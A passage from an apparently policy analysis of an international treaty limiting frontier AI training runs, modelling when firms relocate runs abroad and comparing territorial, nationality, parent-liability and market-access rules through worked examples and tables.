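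Nationality jurisdiction adds an expected penalty. If q is the chance that the home state punishes the firm and S is the size of the penalty, the expected penalty is qS. The firm can avoid it by giving up its nationality, at a cost of N. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so it moves if

> C > M + the smaller of qS and N.

Suppose that moving a training run abroad saves a firm 400 and costs 150, and that the penalty S is 1,000. If the firm cannot change its nationality, a 25% chance of punishment (q = 0.25) cancels its net gain of 250. If it can give up its nationality for 200, moving costs at most 350, including any expected penalty, so it moves whatever q is.

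| Chance of punishment (q) | Expected penalty (qS) | If changing nationality costs 200 | If changing nationality costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Moves and risks the penalty | Moves and risks the penalty |
| 25% | 250 | Moves and changes nationality | Breaks even |
| 40% | 400 | Moves and changes nationality | Stays |

The rule keeps the firm at home only if qS and N are both greater than C minus M, which is 250 here. In this example, doubling the fines would achieve nothing if the firm could still avoid the rule for less than 250. The cheapest way to avoid it is often to use a subsidiary, which brings N close to zero unless the statute makes parent companies liable for their subsidiaries.

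Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the firm knows q, the chance of punishment, although this depends on evidence, foreign help and the politics of the home state. It also treats prison and disgrace as financial losses.

A firm may also save money by moving if power is cheaper or chips are more plentiful abroad. M is then negative, and the firm will leave even if C is zero. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, where energy and investment were plentiful. A territorial law would not cover runs that moved for such reasons. Under a nationality rule, the firm could still move to Abu Dhabi for the cheap power but would have to meet the same safety requirements there. This may be the best argument for nationality jurisdiction, because it doesn't depend on deterring firms from moving.

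### Why a ban is harder to hold than a licence

Under a licensing law, C is the cost of tests, reports and delay. Under a ban, a firm that complies has no model, so C is the whole profit it expected from the model. If that profit is 5,000 and M is still 150, both qS and N have to exceed 4,850. The fine suggested earlier, twice the cost of the run, would be too small. For a run costing 1,000, the fine would be 2,000, and the firm would still move abroad even if punishment were certain.

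Other measures have to close that gap. Suppose 80% of the expected profit comes from customers in the treaty's parties, and those states refuse to admit the model. The gain from moving then falls from 5,000 to 1,000, and both qS and N have to exceed 850. A fine of 2,000 achieves this if the chance of punishment is above 42.5%, which is still high for a run on foreign soil. The loss of chips, home licences and government contracts would have to provide the rest of the deterrence.

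The incentive to break away may also grow as more states join, because a developer that continues after most others have stopped has fewer competitors. No realistic fine would deter a firm that expects its model to be worth trillions, or a government that wants the model for military use. For such cases, MIRI's draft relies on chip controls and, ultimately, force.

### Why people change nationality less easily than companies

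A company can change its nationality with a merger and a shareholder vote, but a person normally needs a new citizenship before giving up the old one, and getting it can take years of residence. An American then has to renounce in person before a consular officer abroad. The US tax code generally treats anyone who renounces with a net worth of $2 million or more as having sold everything they own. A founder whose $5 billion of shares had cost almost nothing would owe about $1 billion at a 20% rate, and the shares may be hard to sell.

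Few people renounce their citizenship. In recent years, about 2,000 to 7,000 names a year have appeared on the US Treasury's list of people who gave up citizenship or long-term residence, although several million Americans live abroad. Renouncing doesn't remove liability for earlier offences, and it can make visits to family difficult.

Applying the treaty to individuals also affects companies, because they need particular people. Suppose a laboratory has re-incorporated in a non-party state, but 120 of the 200 people it needs for a training run are citizens of parties. If the treaty covers individuals, the laboratory must replace those 120 or pay them to accept the risk of prosecution. This makes moving more expensive even when the treaty no longer covers the company itself. A move can also leave many employees behind. The Chinese press reported in 2025 that about forty of Manus's roughly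 120 Chinese staff were to go to Singapore.

As with the threat of arrest, the effect is weaker for researchers who have settled in the host state. It is strongest for founders and senior managers with ties to the home state, who also decide where a training run takes place.

### One run under five rules

An invented case shows how the rules fit together. A laboratory is incorporated and run in Home, a party to the treaty, and owns a subsidiary in Host, a non-party. The subsidiary rents chips from a local cloud company and carries out a training run above the treaty's limit. A citizen of Home leads the work on site. One of her engineers is a citizen of Third, another party, and the others are citizens of Host. The laboratory then sells the model in Home.

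Each column adds or tests one rule. The nationality columns follow the specimen clauses in Illustrations 1 to 3, on the assumption that every party has the same law.

| Act | Ban on runs in Home's territory | Nationality rule for people | Nationality rule for people and firms | Added duty on parents | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's directors approve and pay for the run in Home | No, unless it also bans directing or funding foreign runs | Directors who are citizens | Those directors and the laboratory | Those directors and the laboratory | No |
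| Subsidiary carries out the run in Host | No | No | No | Laboratory must prevent it | No |
| Citizen of Home leads the run | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Citizen of Third works on the run | No | Yes, under Third's law | Yes, under Third's law | Yes, under Third's law | No |
| Citizens of Host work on the run | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud company in Host supplies the chips | No | No | No | No | No |
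| Laboratory sells the model in Home | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A simple territorial ban covers none of these acts. Adding a few words about directing and funding would cover decisions made at head office, and is probably the easiest improvement a drafter could make. The duty on parent companies adds only the central act, the subsidiary's own training run.

If the laboratory re-incorporates in Host but its managers stay in Home, only the headquarters test still covers the company. If the managers move too, the nationality rules no longer cover the laboratory itself, but Home's citizens and the sale are still covered. If the laboratory then sells only in Host and other non-parties, only the nationality rules for individuals still apply.

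### Whether the rule drives firms and states away

Critics can object that nationality jurisdiction gives firms a reason to incorporate elsewhere. An existing firm would have to pay to change its nationality, but a new firm could avoid nearly all of that cost by registering in a non-party state from the start. Its founders would still keep their own citizenship, and if they lived in a party's territory, the headquarters test would cover the company. To escape completely, they would have to live, hire and raise money in non-party states.

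Losing access to the leading researchers, investors and chip suppliers is a serious drawback of moving abroad while they are concentrated in a few countries. If the United States and China were both parties to the treaty, few places outside it could offer all three, but if only a group of middle-sized states had joined, a founder could move to San Francisco and still have access to them. The objection that start-ups will leave is therefore much stronger against a small treaty than a large one, and a state that legislates alone should expect to lose some.

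A purely territorial law encourages firms to move their computation abroad, which is easier than moving the whole company. A nationality rule leads some firms to consider relocating entirely, while others stay. Evidence from taxation suggests that most would stay if the burden were moderate. That evidence is less reassuring for a ban, because no tax saving compares with the value of a frontier model.

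The rule could also keep states from joining. A government with a large AI industry may accept limits at home but refuse to bind its companies everywhere while rivals remain free. Demanding terms have kept an important state out of a treaty before. The United States declined to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. Other states changed those rules in 1994 to win over industrial countries, but the Senate has still not approved the treaty, and The Metals Company was able to take advantage of the country's absence from it. The American objections concerned the whole mining regime, not nationality jurisdiction, so the case is only a partial parallel.

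Most countries would give up very little by adopting a nationality clause, because they have no frontier developer. They would give up more under the territorial limits, because they could lose data centres. MIRI sees a different obstacle for small states, the expense of monitoring non-parties. It suggests that richer parties share the costs and offer new members access to supervised computing clusters. Such an offer could also compensate a country like Malaysia for training runs it agreed to turn away.

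The few states with frontier developers have more to lose, and the treaty cannot work without them. Drafters could make the nationality duty start only when a named group of those states has ratified, so that none of them has to bind its companies abroad before its main rivals do. Until then, each party could apply the duty to report foreign runs, which would burden its companies little and show whether training was moving abroad.
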